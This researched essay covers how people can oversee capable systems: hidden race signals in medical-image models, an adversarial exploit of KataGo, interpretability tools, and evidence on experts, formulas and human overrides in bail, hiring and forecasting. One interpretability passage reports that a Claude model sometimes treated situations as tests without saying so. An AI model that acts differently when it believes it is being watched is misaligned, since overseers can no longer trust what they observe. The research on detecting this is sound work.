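Models can use information in medical images that experts cannot find even when they know it is there. In *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained ordinary image-recognition models to predict patients' recorded race, which was mostly self-reported. Radiologists cannot do this from such images. In the final version (Gichoya and colleagues, *The Lancet Digital Health*, 2022), accuracy is the chance that a model scores a random patient of a given race higher than a random patient of another race, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The models scored 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. They also did well on images from hospitals that had not supplied the training data.

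The researchers then tried to find out what the models were using. Body-mass index alone predicted race with a score of only 0.55, and disease patterns and breast density each scored 0.61. The researchers could not trace the information to one region by covering parts of the images, or to coarse or fine detail by filtering it out. The models still performed well on some images so degraded that radiologists could not tell they were X-rays.

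A radiologist would not know where in an image to look for signs of a patient's race. If a diagnostic model used those signs and missed more disease in Black patients as a result, radiologists who checked its results one image at a time probably wouldn't notice the pattern. A hospital could find it by comparing the model's error rates across racial groups, which requires confirmed diagnoses and a record of each patient's race. Removing race from patients' files would not stop the model from using signs of race in the images, and would make the comparison harder.

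### Where people do well

People are surprisingly good at some optimization problems that they can see. One is the travelling-salesman problem, which is to find the shortest loop through a set of points. In experiments that James MacGregor and Thomas Ormerod published in 1996, people drew loops through 10 or 20 points on a page, and their loops were typically only a few percent longer than the shortest one.

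One reason is probably that good loops look tidy. On a flat page, the shortest loop never crosses itself, because replacing two crossing legs with two that don't cross always makes the loop shorter. An overseer can therefore spot one kind of bad route at a glance, though many loops without crossings are also too long. This skill depends on distance on the page matching how long each leg takes, which it no longer does once a courier has to deal with one-way streets, traffic and delivery times. A delivery company may also care a great deal about the last few percent of improvement.

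People can also recognise some gross errors made by systems far better than they are. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human. Their program won more than 97% of its games, although amateurs could beat it. It let KataGo build a ring of stones and then surrounded the ring. Human players can easily see this danger, but KataGo did not defend the stones until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play. Later attempts to train the weakness away failed against newly trained attackers.

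A computer search found the weakness in KataGo, and people then learned to exploit it. An overseer who watched KataGo's ordinary games would have seen almost nothing wrong. This result supports using software to search for a system's worst cases and then showing them to people, who may be able to judge them well.

A more famous claim for human intuition turned out to be false because it relied on a comparison with a weak algorithm. A 2016 paper in *Nature* reported that players of a computer game called Quantum Moves had beaten an algorithm at moving atoms quickly without disturbing them. In 2018, the physicist Dries Sels showed that a simple algorithm did better than the players, and the authors retracted their paper in 2020.

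### Showing overseers what a model uses

Overseers who can't see the patterns a model uses could perhaps be taught to recognize them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried this with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its internal activity for patterns that influenced its moves, and kept those that were unusual in human games and that another network could learn from examples. They then collected chess positions that illustrated each pattern.

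Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to find the best moves in some of these positions. They then studied AlphaZero's moves and tried new positions based on the same patterns. Their scores rose by between 6 and 42 percentage points. All four received the lessons, so there was no comparison group, and practice alone may explain part of the gain. Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) call the study preliminary in the journal version. The results suggest that people can learn some of what a superhuman system has discovered, but these students were among the best chess players in the world, and the researchers had already discarded patterns that were hard to teach.

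Some of what makes a model strong may have no familiar human equivalent. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a chess model of grandmaster strength. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, in its early layers with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength, accuracy fell to 50–65%.

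Another approach is to translate a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two language models to do this together. One turns the numbers inside a target model into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the numbers, but training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand.

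The descriptions were still useful. When Anthropic audited its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release, they indicated that the model sometimes treated a situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. The researchers used other methods to support these findings. In a separate benchmark, AI agents investigating a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave did better with the translation tool than without it. Such tests are valuable because the researchers know the right answer, whereas an overseer reading a fluent description of an unfamiliar case has no easy way to tell if it is wrong.

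In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team had shifted its main effort from fully explaining how neural networks work to research that can help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that models can increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss more. Translation into text is proving workable, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on it, but the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar move away from complete explanations in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

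Some researchers are more optimistic about complete explanations. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay by Cammarata from the company Goodfire, argues that people can now understand most individual neurons even in very large models, and that earlier networks looked tangled for mostly fixable reasons. If so, this would remove a large obstacle. But a model's answer can depend on thousands of neurons acting together, and Halford's participants were already guessing at five variables, even though they understood each one. An overseer would still need software to work out which combinations mattered, and some way to check that software.

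## Why simple formulas predict better than experts

An overseer who disagrees with a model is often weighing the same facts differently. For about a century, researchers have tested how well experts weigh facts by taking cases with known outcomes and comparing the experts' predictions with those of formulas simple enough to work out on paper.

### A parole score from 1928

In the 1920s, the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 men paroled from three Illinois prisons. He listed 21 factors, including a man's age, his offence, his earlier convictions and whether he had ever held a job. He gave each man one point for every favourable factor and added up the points. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five points.

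Burgess compared his score with the opinions of prison psychiatrists. According to figures reproduced in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, two of the psychiatrists were right 85% and 80% of the time when they predicted success, against 76% for the score. When they predicted failure, they were right only 30% and 51% of the time, against 69% for the score. Recht, using a cut-off of ten points, gives the score's accuracy as 86% for success and 51% for failure. On both sets of figures, the score compared well with the psychiatrists. It also gave a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists marked some cases as doubtful.

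Burgess already knew how these paroles had ended, which could have made his score look more accurate than it was. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) argues that this hardly matters, because he had so many cases and did not tune the weights. Illinois was convinced enough to employ sociologists in the 1930s to score male prisoners due before the parole board, as Laune describes in *A Technique for Developing Criteria of Parolability*.

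### What Meehl compared

The psychologist Paul Meehl turned such comparisons into a general question in his 1954 book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Clinical judgement, in his sense, means combining the facts of a case in one's head to reach a prediction, while mechanical prediction combines them by a fixed rule or formula. A mechanical rule is also actuarial if it rests on past frequencies. The income limit for a tax credit is mechanical but not actuarial, since nobody derived it from earlier applicants' outcomes.

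Meehl compared experts with formulas only on predictions with a short list of possible outcomes, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend. The experts had to have at least the facts that went into the formula, and he judged both by how well they did on average over all the cases.

One study compared how well an equation and counsellors predicted the grades of 162 first-year students at the University of Minnesota. A clerk entered each student's high-school rank and aptitude score into an equation based on an earlier class. The counsellors had both numbers, several more tests and an eight-page form, and they also interviewed each student. Among the women, the equation's predictions correlated with actual grades at 0.70 and the counsellors' at 0.69. Among the men, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.35. Meehl's book treated this as a tie, but Grove and Meehl later called the difference among the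 men significant.

Another study in the book separates gathering facts from combining them. Skilled judges read notes of clients' first interviews and rated each client on several factors. A crude formula that combined their ratings predicted the clients' later progress fairly well, with a correlation of 0.52 in a fresh sample of 47. When the same judges predicted progress directly from the same notes, their predictions had no validity, and the judges did not agree with one another.

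Meehl counted 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strictly one chose them. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better, and a critic soon showed that the exception rested on a statistical error. But Meehl warned that nearly all the studies dealt with predicting success in training, a return to crime, or recovery from psychosis. He also pointed out that readers knew little about the clinicians' skill, and that researchers had tested some of the formulas on the same cases they had used to fit them.

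### What later reviews found

By the 1990s there were enough studies to answer most of these worries. Grove and Meehl describe a search that found 136, on subjects ranging from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy. They counted a study as a win only if the gap in accuracy was at least about as large as the gap between 50% and 60% correct. Formulas won 64 studies, experts won 8, and 64 were roughly tied. The experts had extra information in most studies and never had less. The eight studies that experts won had nothing obvious in common, and the experts' experience and training made little difference. The full report, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), put the average advantage of formulas at about 10%.

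Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues reached a similar result in 2006 for predictions by mental health practitioners. According to Recht's summary of their 48 most rigorous comparisons, 52% favoured statistical methods, 38% were about even and 10% favoured the clinicians.

*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) combined 17 studies of hiring and university admissions. The table gives the average correlation between prediction and outcome.

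| Outcome | Formula | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Promotion | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Results in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| University grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.44 means picking the better of two random applicants only about 65% of the time, compared with 59% for a correlation of 0.28 and 50% for a coin toss. Formulas are also prone to overfitting, meaning that they always look better on the cases used to fit them than on new ones. When Kuncel and colleagues made the strictest allowance for this, formulas lost their advantage for two of the five outcomes. In one small sample of 38 students, faculty ratings clearly beat the formula.

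Intensive care is a larger exception. *Mortality predictions in the intensive care unit* (2006) pooled 12 studies and found that physicians, judging within 24 hours of admission, predicted which patients would survive better than scoring systems did. The review measured accuracy as a ratio of odds, and the physicians' ratio was 1.92 times the scoring systems', with a margin of error from 1.19 to 3.08. The physicians could see things at the bedside that the scores leave out. They may also have influenced the outcome, since a doctor who expects a patient to die may treat that patient differently. Even so, Recht goes too far in saying that statistical prediction is never worse.

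### Why experts fall short

The psychologist Egon Brunswik compared a judge to someone looking at the outcome through a lens made of cues, such as test scores and interview answers. To use this lens model, researchers fit two linear formulas, which multiply each cue by a weight and add the results. One formula predicts the outcome from the cues. The other predicts what the judge will say. Four numbers then describe the situation:

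- *R*ₑ is the correlation between the first formula's predictions and the outcome, so it measures how predictable the outcome is from the cues.
- *G* is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It is high if the judge weights the cues well.
- *R*ₛ is the correlation between the judge's actual judgements and the formula fitted to them. It is high if the judge is consistent.
- *C* is the correlation between what the two formulas miss. It is high if the judge departs from the usual weights for good reasons.

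The correlation between the judgements and the outcome is

*r* = *G* *R*ₑ *R*ₛ + *C* √(1 − *R*ₑ²) √(1 − *R*ₛ²).

The correlation between the formula fitted to the judge and the outcome is *G* *R*ₑ. If *C* is zero, the judge's correlation with the outcome is *R*ₛ times that. Nobody is perfectly consistent, so *R*ₛ is below 1, and a formula that merely imitates the judge will predict better than the judge.

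Suppose that *G* is 0.9, *R*ₑ is 0.6 and *R*ₛ is 0.8. The imitation's predictions then correlate 0.54 with the outcome, and the judge's correlate 0.43 if *C* is zero. To match the imitation, the judge would need a *C* of about 0.23. In the research that Kuncel and colleagues cite, *C* is usually zero or very small. People depart from their usual weights, giving more importance to the interview for one candidate and to past achievements for another, but these departures seldom help.

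Researchers call this imitation "judgemental bootstrapping". Lewis Goldberg demonstrated it in 1970 with clinicians who used a personality test to distinguish psychotic patients from neurotic ones. Most of the clinicians did worse than a formula fitted to their own judgements. The formula does better because it removes the judge's random error, but it keeps the systematic error. If an interviewer underrates older applicants, a formula fitted to the interviewer's judgements will underrate them every time.

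### An example with three cues

Suppose a company scores each applicant on a skills test, a work sample and an interview. Each score shows how many standard deviations the applicant is above or below average, and the three scores are unrelated. The weights that best predict job performance are 3 for the test, 2 for the work sample and 1 for the interview. The interviewer remembers the conversation best and uses weights of 1, 2 and 3.

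Ann scores +1, +1 and −1. Bill scores −1, −1 and +2. With the best weights, Ann gets 3 + 2 − 1 = 4 and Bill gets −3 − 2 + 2 = −3. With equal weights, Ann gets 1 and Bill gets 0. With the interviewer's weights, Ann gets 1 + 2 − 3 = 0 and Bill gets −1 − 2 + 6 = 3, so the interviewer hires Bill.

Over many applicants, the lens model gives the results below if the best formula has a correlation of 0.6 with performance, the interviewer's consistency is 0.8 and *C* is zero.

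| Method | Correlation with performance | Chance of picking the better of two applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Best weights | 0.60 | 70% |
| Equal weights | 0.56 | 69% |
| Formula that imitates the interviewer | 0.43 | 64% |
| Interviewer | 0.34 | 61% |

Equal weights do almost as well as the best ones, although one of the true weights is three times another. Robyn Dawes made this point in 1979. The two totals rise and fall together for most applicants, with a correlation in this example of

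(3 + 2 + 1) / √(3 × (3² + 2² + 1²)) = 0.93.

If each pair of cues had a correlation of 0.5, as cues about the same person often do, the figure would be 0.98. So choosing relevant cues and knowing whether each one raises or lowers the prediction matters much more than getting the weights exactly right. When a company has only a few past cases, its estimates of the best weights may be poor enough that equal weights predict better.

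Equal weighting requires putting the scores on a common scale first. Otherwise, a test marked out of 800 will far outweigh an interview marked out of 10. This may help explain why Grove and Meehl found that plain sums of raw scores did worse than fitted weights.

### Why scoring by averages favours a formula

Recht argues that the result follows almost automatically from how Meehl set up the contest. Each person in a group has a file of data and an outcome *y*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster uses each file to make a prediction *p*. Once the outcomes are known, each prediction gets a penalty *S*(*p*, *y*), and the forecaster with the lowest average penalty wins.

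Now sort the people into groups with identical files. The forecaster has nothing to go on but the file, so everyone in a group gets the same prediction. If the event happens to a fraction *q* of a group, the group's average penalty is

*q* *S*(*p*, 1) + (1 − *q*) *S*(*p*, 0).

This expression doesn't refer to any particular person. The overall average penalty is the average of the groups' penalties, weighted by group size, so the best strategy is to choose the best *p* for each group separately. That choice depends only on *q*, whichever penalty is used.

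The Brier score, a common penalty for probability forecasts, is the squared difference (*p* − *y*)². The group's average penalty is then

*q*(*p* − 1)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The forecaster can't change the second term. The first term is zero when *p* equals *q*, so the best prediction for each group is the event's rate in that group.

For example, suppose 100 loan applicants have identical files and 30 of them will default. Predicting 30% for everyone gives an average penalty of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Suppose a loan officer instead predicts 10% for half of them and 50% for the other half, for reasons unrelated to who will default. The predictions still average 30%, so they have no overall bias, but each one is 0.2 away from the true rate. This inconsistency adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the average penalty, bringing it to 0.25.

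The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating their true beliefs. Some natural-looking alternatives are improper. If the penalty were the absolute difference between *p* and *y*, the group's average penalty would be 0.3(1 − *p*) + 0.7*p* = 0.3 + 0.4*p*. This is lowest when *p* is 0, so a forecaster who believed that 30% would default would do best by saying 0%. Anyone who scores overseers on their stated probabilities needs a proper rule, or the overseers will have a reason to misreport what they think.

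The derivation has two gaps. First, nobody knows *q* in advance, so a forecaster has to estimate it from past cases, which works only if the future resembles the past. When files contain many variables, few people will have identical files, so the estimate must come from a model that pools similar cases. Second, the derivation doesn't rule out an expert who has learned the rates and applies them consistently, although in the studies experts rarely did this.

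### The broken leg

Many clinicians object that formulas treat people as members of groups rather than as individuals. In 1942 the psychologist Gordon Allport argued that a delinquent's chances of reoffending depend on the pattern of his own life, whatever proportion of similar boys reoffend. Ten years later Austin Bradford Hill, a pioneer of the randomised clinical trial, replied that if every patient were truly unique, a doctor's experience of earlier patients would be useless too.

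Meehl took the objection further than most of its supporters. In his example, an actuarial table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will predict that he will stay home, and the table will be wrong because it has no entry for broken legs.

Meehl accepted that clinicians might notice such things. He wanted someone to record the cases in which a clinician says "this one is different" and count how often the clinician is right. As with any overseer's interventions, departures from a table's yes/no predictions raise accuracy only if more than half of them are right. A clinician who departs from the table 20 times and is right 5 times has corrected 5 errors and introduced 15.

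The example is persuasive because a broken leg is easy to see and almost rules out a trip to the cinema. A hunch that a parolee is sincere is less clear and less decisive. If experts could reliably spot real exceptions, the extra information they had in most of the 136 studies should have let them beat the formulas in more than 8. An exception that keeps recurring can also be added to the formula as a new cue. In Meehl's time, a formula could use only information that a clerk could code, but Recht points out that language models can now process detailed medical records, so software could now use a note about a broken leg.

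### Where formulas fall short

Recht accepts Meehl's result but thinks the game is "rigged" because it includes only questions with a few possible answers, data that a machine can read and a score averaged over everyone. Once people have put a problem in that form, a machine can solve it. This fairly describes the limits of the evidence, which doesn't show that a formula could diagnose a patient nobody has examined. Meehl himself thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions. But parole boards do face a question with two answers, and they had the same kinds of facts as Burgess.

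Average accuracy can also leave out something that matters. Burgess's 21 factors included the nationality of a prisoner's father. That may have improved the predictions, but many people would think it wrong to keep a man in prison because of his father's nationality, and measures of accuracy don't reflect that objection. A judge or a doctor may also give weight to how a decision affects the person it concerns, which these measures don't include.

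A good prediction may not answer the question the decision-maker faces. *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004), an online notebook on this research, highlights legal scholar Sonja Starr's argument that the risk of someone reoffending under present conditions is different from how a longer or shorter sentence would change that risk. Even if a formula ranked offenders perfectly by risk, a judge could still have no idea whether prison would make any of them less likely to reoffend.

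Formulas also go out of date. Technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems for this reason, but according to Recht, medical risk scores may stay the same for decades even though they lose their value within years. Missing data is another problem, because statisticians have no very good way to handle it. Kuncel and colleagues are less worried about change, at least in hiring. The qualities that make a good manager have stayed much the same for decades, and a linear formula keeps most of its accuracy unless a cue starts to predict the opposite outcome. If circumstances did change, they would ask experts for new weights to use in the formula rather than go back to judging each case by intuition.

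Recht's last concern is that practitioners who defer to software all day may lose their expertise, and that following rules is dull enough to make them complacent. That would also harm the formulas, because they can depend on human judgment. The formula that successfully predicted outcomes from interview notes was built entirely on ratings by judges who could not predict anything themselves.

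## What happens when people may override a formula

The studies that Meehl and his successors reviewed mostly compared experts and formulas working separately. In many courts and companies today, a person sees the formula's answer and then decides whether to accept it. That person should be able to do better than the formula alone by overriding it only in rare cases where they know a decisive fact it leaves out, such as a broken leg. Meehl wanted someone to count how often such exceptions are right, and researchers have since done something close to that for judges, prison and probation staff, hiring managers and sales planners. The sales planners' overrides helped a little on average, but most of the overrides by the other groups did harm.

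### Why bail decisions are hard to score

The most detailed evidence comes from a large American city where judges decide whether to release people before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 cases that 62 judges handled there between 2016 and 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report with a recommendation and two risk scores, one for missing a court date and one for a new arrest. Like Burgess's parole score, these scores came from a points system based on facts such as age and earlier convictions. The algorithm recommended releasing about 84% of defendants. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

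When a judge overrides the algorithm to release someone, the court later learns whether that person missed a court date or was arrested again. But when a judge overrides it to detain someone, nobody learns what that person would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. In this court, anywhere from none to 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, depending on what one assumes about the detained defendants.

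Using only the released defendants would not solve the problem. If judges rightly detained the low-scoring defendants whose files looked most alarming, the low-scoring defendants they released would be safer than low-scoring defendants in general. The algorithm would then look better than it is.

### Comparing judges with the algorithm

The judges also differed in how many defendants they released, from just over 70% to more than 95%. A judge who releases only the safest 70% should see less misconduct than one who releases 95%, even if both would rank the defendants in the same order. The stricter judge is more cautious but no better at prediction. Counting every error equally would not be sensible either. Only about 15% of defendants would commit misconduct if released, so releasing almost everyone would produce the fewest errors.

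Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who releases fewer people than the algorithm recommends but follows its ranking does exactly as well as the algorithm on this test, so any difference must come from which people the judge released.

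This test requires an estimate of how much misconduct the low-scoring 80% would have committed if all of them had gone free. The court's judges worked in rotation, so among people arrested at the same time and place, defendants were assigned to judges almost by chance, and each judge saw a similar mix of people. Some judges released nearly all of their low-scoring defendants, so almost none of those outcomes were missing. The misconduct rate among those defendants is therefore a good estimate for low-scoring defendants in general.

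To use the data from every judge, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released. They fitted a straight line and extended it to a release rate of 100%. For example, if judges who release 80% of a group see misconduct in 12% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see it in 13%, the line reaches 14% at full release. The researchers repeated this for a range of cut-offs on the risk score, which gave them the algorithm's misconduct rate at each judge's release rate.

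Extending a line beyond the data is risky, but this extension was short. Even when the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge at each cut-off, and allowed for the best and worst cases among the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

### What the overrides did

Overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, compared with following the algorithm at the same release rates. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. These figures come from the 2023 working paper. In the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies*, Angelova and colleagues repeat the 90% figure and again report that most judges made overrides no better than random.

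Judges appear to have done worse than chance at choosing whom to release. The people they released committed misconduct 15.9% of the time, compared with an estimated 14.7% for all defendants. Judges released 83% of defendants, which implies that the other 17% would have committed misconduct only about 9% of the time. That number has a wide margin of error, but it suggests that the judges were not, on the whole, detaining the riskier people. The researchers estimate that following the algorithm's ranking would have prevented about 300 offences a year without detaining more people. If the court had instead released everyone, about 1,950 more people a year, the rate of misconduct among released defendants would have fallen, although the total would have risen slightly.

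The shares of good and bad judges are less certain than the average effect. The standard error is 6 percentage points for the 90% figure and 14 for the nearly 70% figure, so the true share of judges who beat the algorithm could be close to zero or more than a fifth. But the differences between judges were not just luck, since a judge's results in the first and second halves of the period had a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise.

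These judges had little opportunity to find a broken leg. They usually decided from the written report before the hearing, which typically lasted less than five minutes. Judges who questioned defendants at length might do better. But the algorithm was also simple, and when the researchers gave the same facts to a more sophisticated one, the estimated share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose to 95%.

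### What the better judges did differently

The data are too noisy to measure any one judge's performance reliably. The researchers therefore separated the judges who very probably did worse than the algorithm from the rest, who had a better chance of beating it. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar scores. Years of experience, political affiliation and having a law degree did not clearly predict which group a judge was in. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

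To find out what did matter, the researchers trained a model to imitate each group's decisions using only the facts available to the algorithm, much as Goldberg had done with clinicians. The two imitations performed almost identically, and both were slightly worse than the algorithm. The weaker judges did worse than their imitation, as most of Goldberg's clinicians had, but the better judges did better than theirs, so they must have been using something the algorithm did not have. In the lens model, their *C* was above zero.

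The weaker judges' misconduct rate was 3.5 percentage points higher than the algorithm's. How they generally weighed the facts the algorithm used explained only 0.7 points of this, and most of the gap came from decisions that departed from their usual weighting. The better judges' rate was 1.5 points lower than the algorithm's, but that advantage is probably somewhat exaggerated because the researchers used the same cases to sort the judges and to measure them, a form of the optimizer's curse.

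The reports contained information the algorithm didn't use, and the better and weaker judges responded to it differently. The weaker judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct very well. They were more willing to release people whose reports noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to others, which did predict it. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, and less to race.

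The weaker judges also reacted more to vivid events. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate barely changed. Such a case provides almost no information about the next defendant, and usually a different judge had released the person. Among all judges, the release rate dropped 10 points for non-white defendants, with no clear drop for white defendants. The extra detentions did not noticeably reduce the misconduct rate among the people released.

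The better judges may have succeeded partly because of the release conditions they set. They were 9 percentage points more likely to impose drug and alcohol conditions and 13 points more likely to require supervision, while the weaker judges relied more on money bail. Treatment and supervision may have kept some people out of trouble, which would make the better judges' predictions look more accurate than they were. An algorithm that only recommends release or detention cannot set such conditions.

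### Whether judges have other aims

A judge might knowingly accept more misconduct for something the score leaves out, such as keeping a parent with their children. A higher misconduct rate would not then show poor judgement. This objection would be very strong for sentencing, where judges may weigh several aims. It is weaker for bail in this city, because the law allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. A judge who pursues other aims may predict well but still fails at the task the law sets.

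Angelova and colleagues also tested several versions of the objection. To allow for judges who cared more about serious crimes than missed court dates, they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, and 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. About a third of judges did produce smaller racial gaps than the algorithm among defendants equally likely to commit misconduct. But the more accurate judges also tended to be fairer, so a trade-off between accuracy and racial fairness is unlikely to explain the results. Within every group the researchers defined by race, age, education or seriousness of charge, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm. These tests can't exclude every possible aim, but anyone who defends the overrides by appealing to another aim has to name it and explain why it justifies the extra misconduct.

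Judges also want to avoid blame, though they are unlikely to say so. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake, but nobody can see that a detained person would have behaved well. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a study by the economist Alex Albright of a 2011 Kentucky law that separated this motive from prediction. Judges already knew whether each defendant's risk was low, moderate or high, and the law recommended that they set no money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. The risk assessment stayed the same, but lenient decisions rose by 50% for defendants just below the high-risk cut-off and did not change for those just above it. Albright attributes the rise to judges being able to share the blame for a bad outcome with the legislature.

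In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments*, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) found no sign that judges made the public safer by overriding a risk score's recommendations to release people. Judges who usually followed these recommendations released more than three times as many defendants as judges who seldom did, but the defendants assigned to the two groups of judges reoffended at the same rate.

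### A randomised trial

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, was less favourable to the algorithm. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases in which a judge decided whether to require cash bail or release the person without a deposit. In a random half of the cases, the judge saw a recommendation based on the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used risk score. Seeing the recommendation made judges agree with it about 6 percentage points more often but did not significantly change their error rate.

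Random assignment makes it possible to compare errors that nobody can observe directly. The researchers could not see how often judges required cash bail from someone who would have committed no crime without it, but they could count the people who were released without a deposit and committed no crime. Apart from chance, the share of defendants who would commit no crime if released this way is the same whether or not the judge sees the score. So if judges who see the score release two more of these people per hundred cases, they must also require needless cash bail from two fewer.

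Evaluating the score on its own is harder because it never decided cases alone in the trial. When a judge required cash bail and the score recommended release, no one could observe what the defendant would have done if released without cash bail. The researchers could therefore calculate only upper and lower limits on the score's performance. Even with that uncertainty, they found that following the score automatically would have led to more needless cash bail than the judges' own decisions. Llama 3, a language model from 2024, was also harsher than the judges when given the same facts as the score.

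Whether this makes the judges better than the score depends on how bad each error is. If needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who commits a new crime, the judges clearly did better. If the two errors are equally bad, the overall comparison is inconclusive. The researchers tried ratios from 0.01 to 100, and the score was not clearly better at any of them.

This does not necessarily contradict Angelova and colleagues, who set the algorithm to release the same share of defendants as each judge did. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the Wisconsin score with its built-in cut-off, which was stricter than the judges'. A score can rank people well and still recommend cash bail for too many of them, and changing the cut-off might fix much of the problem. The trial results are also preliminary, covering about 40% of the cases enrolled, and the researchers present them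 mainly as an illustration of their method. But they are a good reason to test a score and its cut-off in the court that will use them before limiting judges' discretion.

### Overrides in prisons and in hiring

Prison and probation services use similar scores to classify offenders by risk, and many let staff move a person to a higher or lower level. *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use in structured risk assessments* (2025) covers 21 studies of eight such tools. Some of the studies separately analysed the offenders whose levels staff had changed. Among these offenders, the chance that a random reoffender ranked above a random non-reoffender was 67% before the change and 59% after it. Guessing would give 50%, so the overrides removed almost half of the tools' advantage over guessing for this group. Part of the drop may have occurred because a higher risk level can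 bring closer supervision, which may prevent some offences.

Hiring managers face the selective labels problem too, since a company never sees how a rejected applicant would have performed. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could still hire whomever they liked. The companies were mainly concerned about turnover, because half of the workers left within about three months, and the first weeks of that time were paid training.

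The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone while passing over an applicant with a better colour. They calculated the exception rate by dividing the total by the largest number of exceptions possible with those applicants. An exception rate one standard deviation higher went with job stays about 6% to 7% shorter. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those who made more of them should have had better hires. The test also helped less where managers made more exceptions. Introducing it lengthened job stays by about 26% at a workplace with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

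The green applicants whom managers passed over did not seem unusually weak. When the companies hired some of them later, they stayed about 14% longer than the reds whom managers had chosen ahead of them. Passed-over yellows stayed about 12% longer than such reds. Greens also seemed to stay slightly longer than the yellows chosen ahead of them, but that difference could be chance. Managers did not seem to be giving up long stays for faster workers either, since exceptions were not associated with higher output per hour where the companies measured it.

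The study's weakest point is that the researchers saw who was hired but not who received an offer. A manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would appear to have made an exception. The result still held when they looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where it is less likely that every green applicant had declined.

### When overrides help

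Sales planners have a better record, partly because they often know about events that are missing from their software's data. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies based in Britain. On average, planners changed 75% of the software's forecasts. In three of the companies, the changes reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 percentage points.

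Large changes tended to improve accuracy, while small ones made little difference or did harm. Fildes and Goodwin think this is because a large change takes nerve, so planners make one only when they have solid information, such as news of a coming promotion. Planners seemed to make many of the small changes mainly to show that they had done some work. Downward changes also helped much more than upward ones, more than a third of which were in the wrong direction. Planners seem to have been too optimistic about sales. If the three companies had banned upward changes and kept the downward ones, error would have fallen by more than 20 points.

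Later evidence on overrides is also mixed. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2024) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that overrides typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products.

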